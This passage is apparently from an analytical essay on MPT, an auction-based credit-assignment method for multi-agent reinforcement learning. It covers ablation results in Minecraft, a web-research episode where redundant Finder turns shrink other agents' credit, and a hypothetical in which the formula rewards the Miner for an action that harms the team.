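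The agents stayed active. After reinforcement learning, the Logger's share of the turns at the end of a Minecraft episode fell from about 80% to 45%, while the Miner's rose from about 10% to 40%. Running several copies of each agent also provided backups. When each agent was unavailable 90% of the time, a swarm of twelve still earned about 33 points, compared with 19 for a swarm of three.

Two further training runs help separate the effects of bidding. When the agents took turns, the team reached about 15 points, compared with 42 for MPT at the same stage. But taking turns is a weak alternative because it makes the Smith act even when there is nothing to craft. When the auction stayed the same but random numbers replaced the bids in the credit formula, the team reached 31 points.

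The learned bids therefore seem to improve credit, though perhaps only because they pass more of it back. The random numbers averaged 0.5, while the winning bid was 0.8 in five of the seven Minecraft decisions that Xu and colleagues describe in detail. They don't report a run with a fixed share of 0.8, which would test this, or a run that keeps the auction but gives every agent the team reward.

### Credit for unnecessary turns

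One published web-research episode shows how the formula can misplace credit. The question was where the film *Legend of the Lost* was shot. The Searcher found a Wikipedia article and the Opener opened it, revealing that filming took place near Tripoli, Libya. The Finder then won four turns in a row, searching the page for "Libya", "Ghadames" and "Libya" again before giving the answer.

Every winning bid was 0.8. With a reward of 1 for the right answer, the formula gives the Searcher 0.07, the Opener 0.08 and the Finder a total of 0.59, and discards the rest. If the Finder had answered at once, the Searcher would have received 0.13 and the Opener 0.16. The three extra searches halved the credit of the Searcher and the Opener, which had found the answer.

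In a market where income accumulates, the Finder would profit from such delays. MPT's training doesn't reward them this way, because it scores each action by that turn's credit. The first extra search received 0.10, while an immediate right answer would have received 0.20. However, training the bids may not correct the waste. If the team answers correctly whichever agent acts, both versions score 1, and the program discards the comparison.

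The formula can also favour an action that harms the team. Suppose the Miner can leave the Smith in either of two situations. In the first, the Smith bids 0.4 and its turn is worth 30, so the Miner receives 12. In the second, the Smith bids 0.8 because it is the only agent that can make progress, but its turn is worth only 20. The Miner then receives 16, although the team does worse. The Miner's credit therefore fails Wolpert and Tumer's condition, even though the bids are trained on the team's result.

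Xu and colleagues don't report any agent learning to create such bottlenecks. The rising scores and the advantage over random shares are evidence against a severe problem, but they don't rule out milder cases. Replaying the trained agents' actions against alternatives, as C3 does, would show how often the action with the higher credit leaves the team with a lower score.
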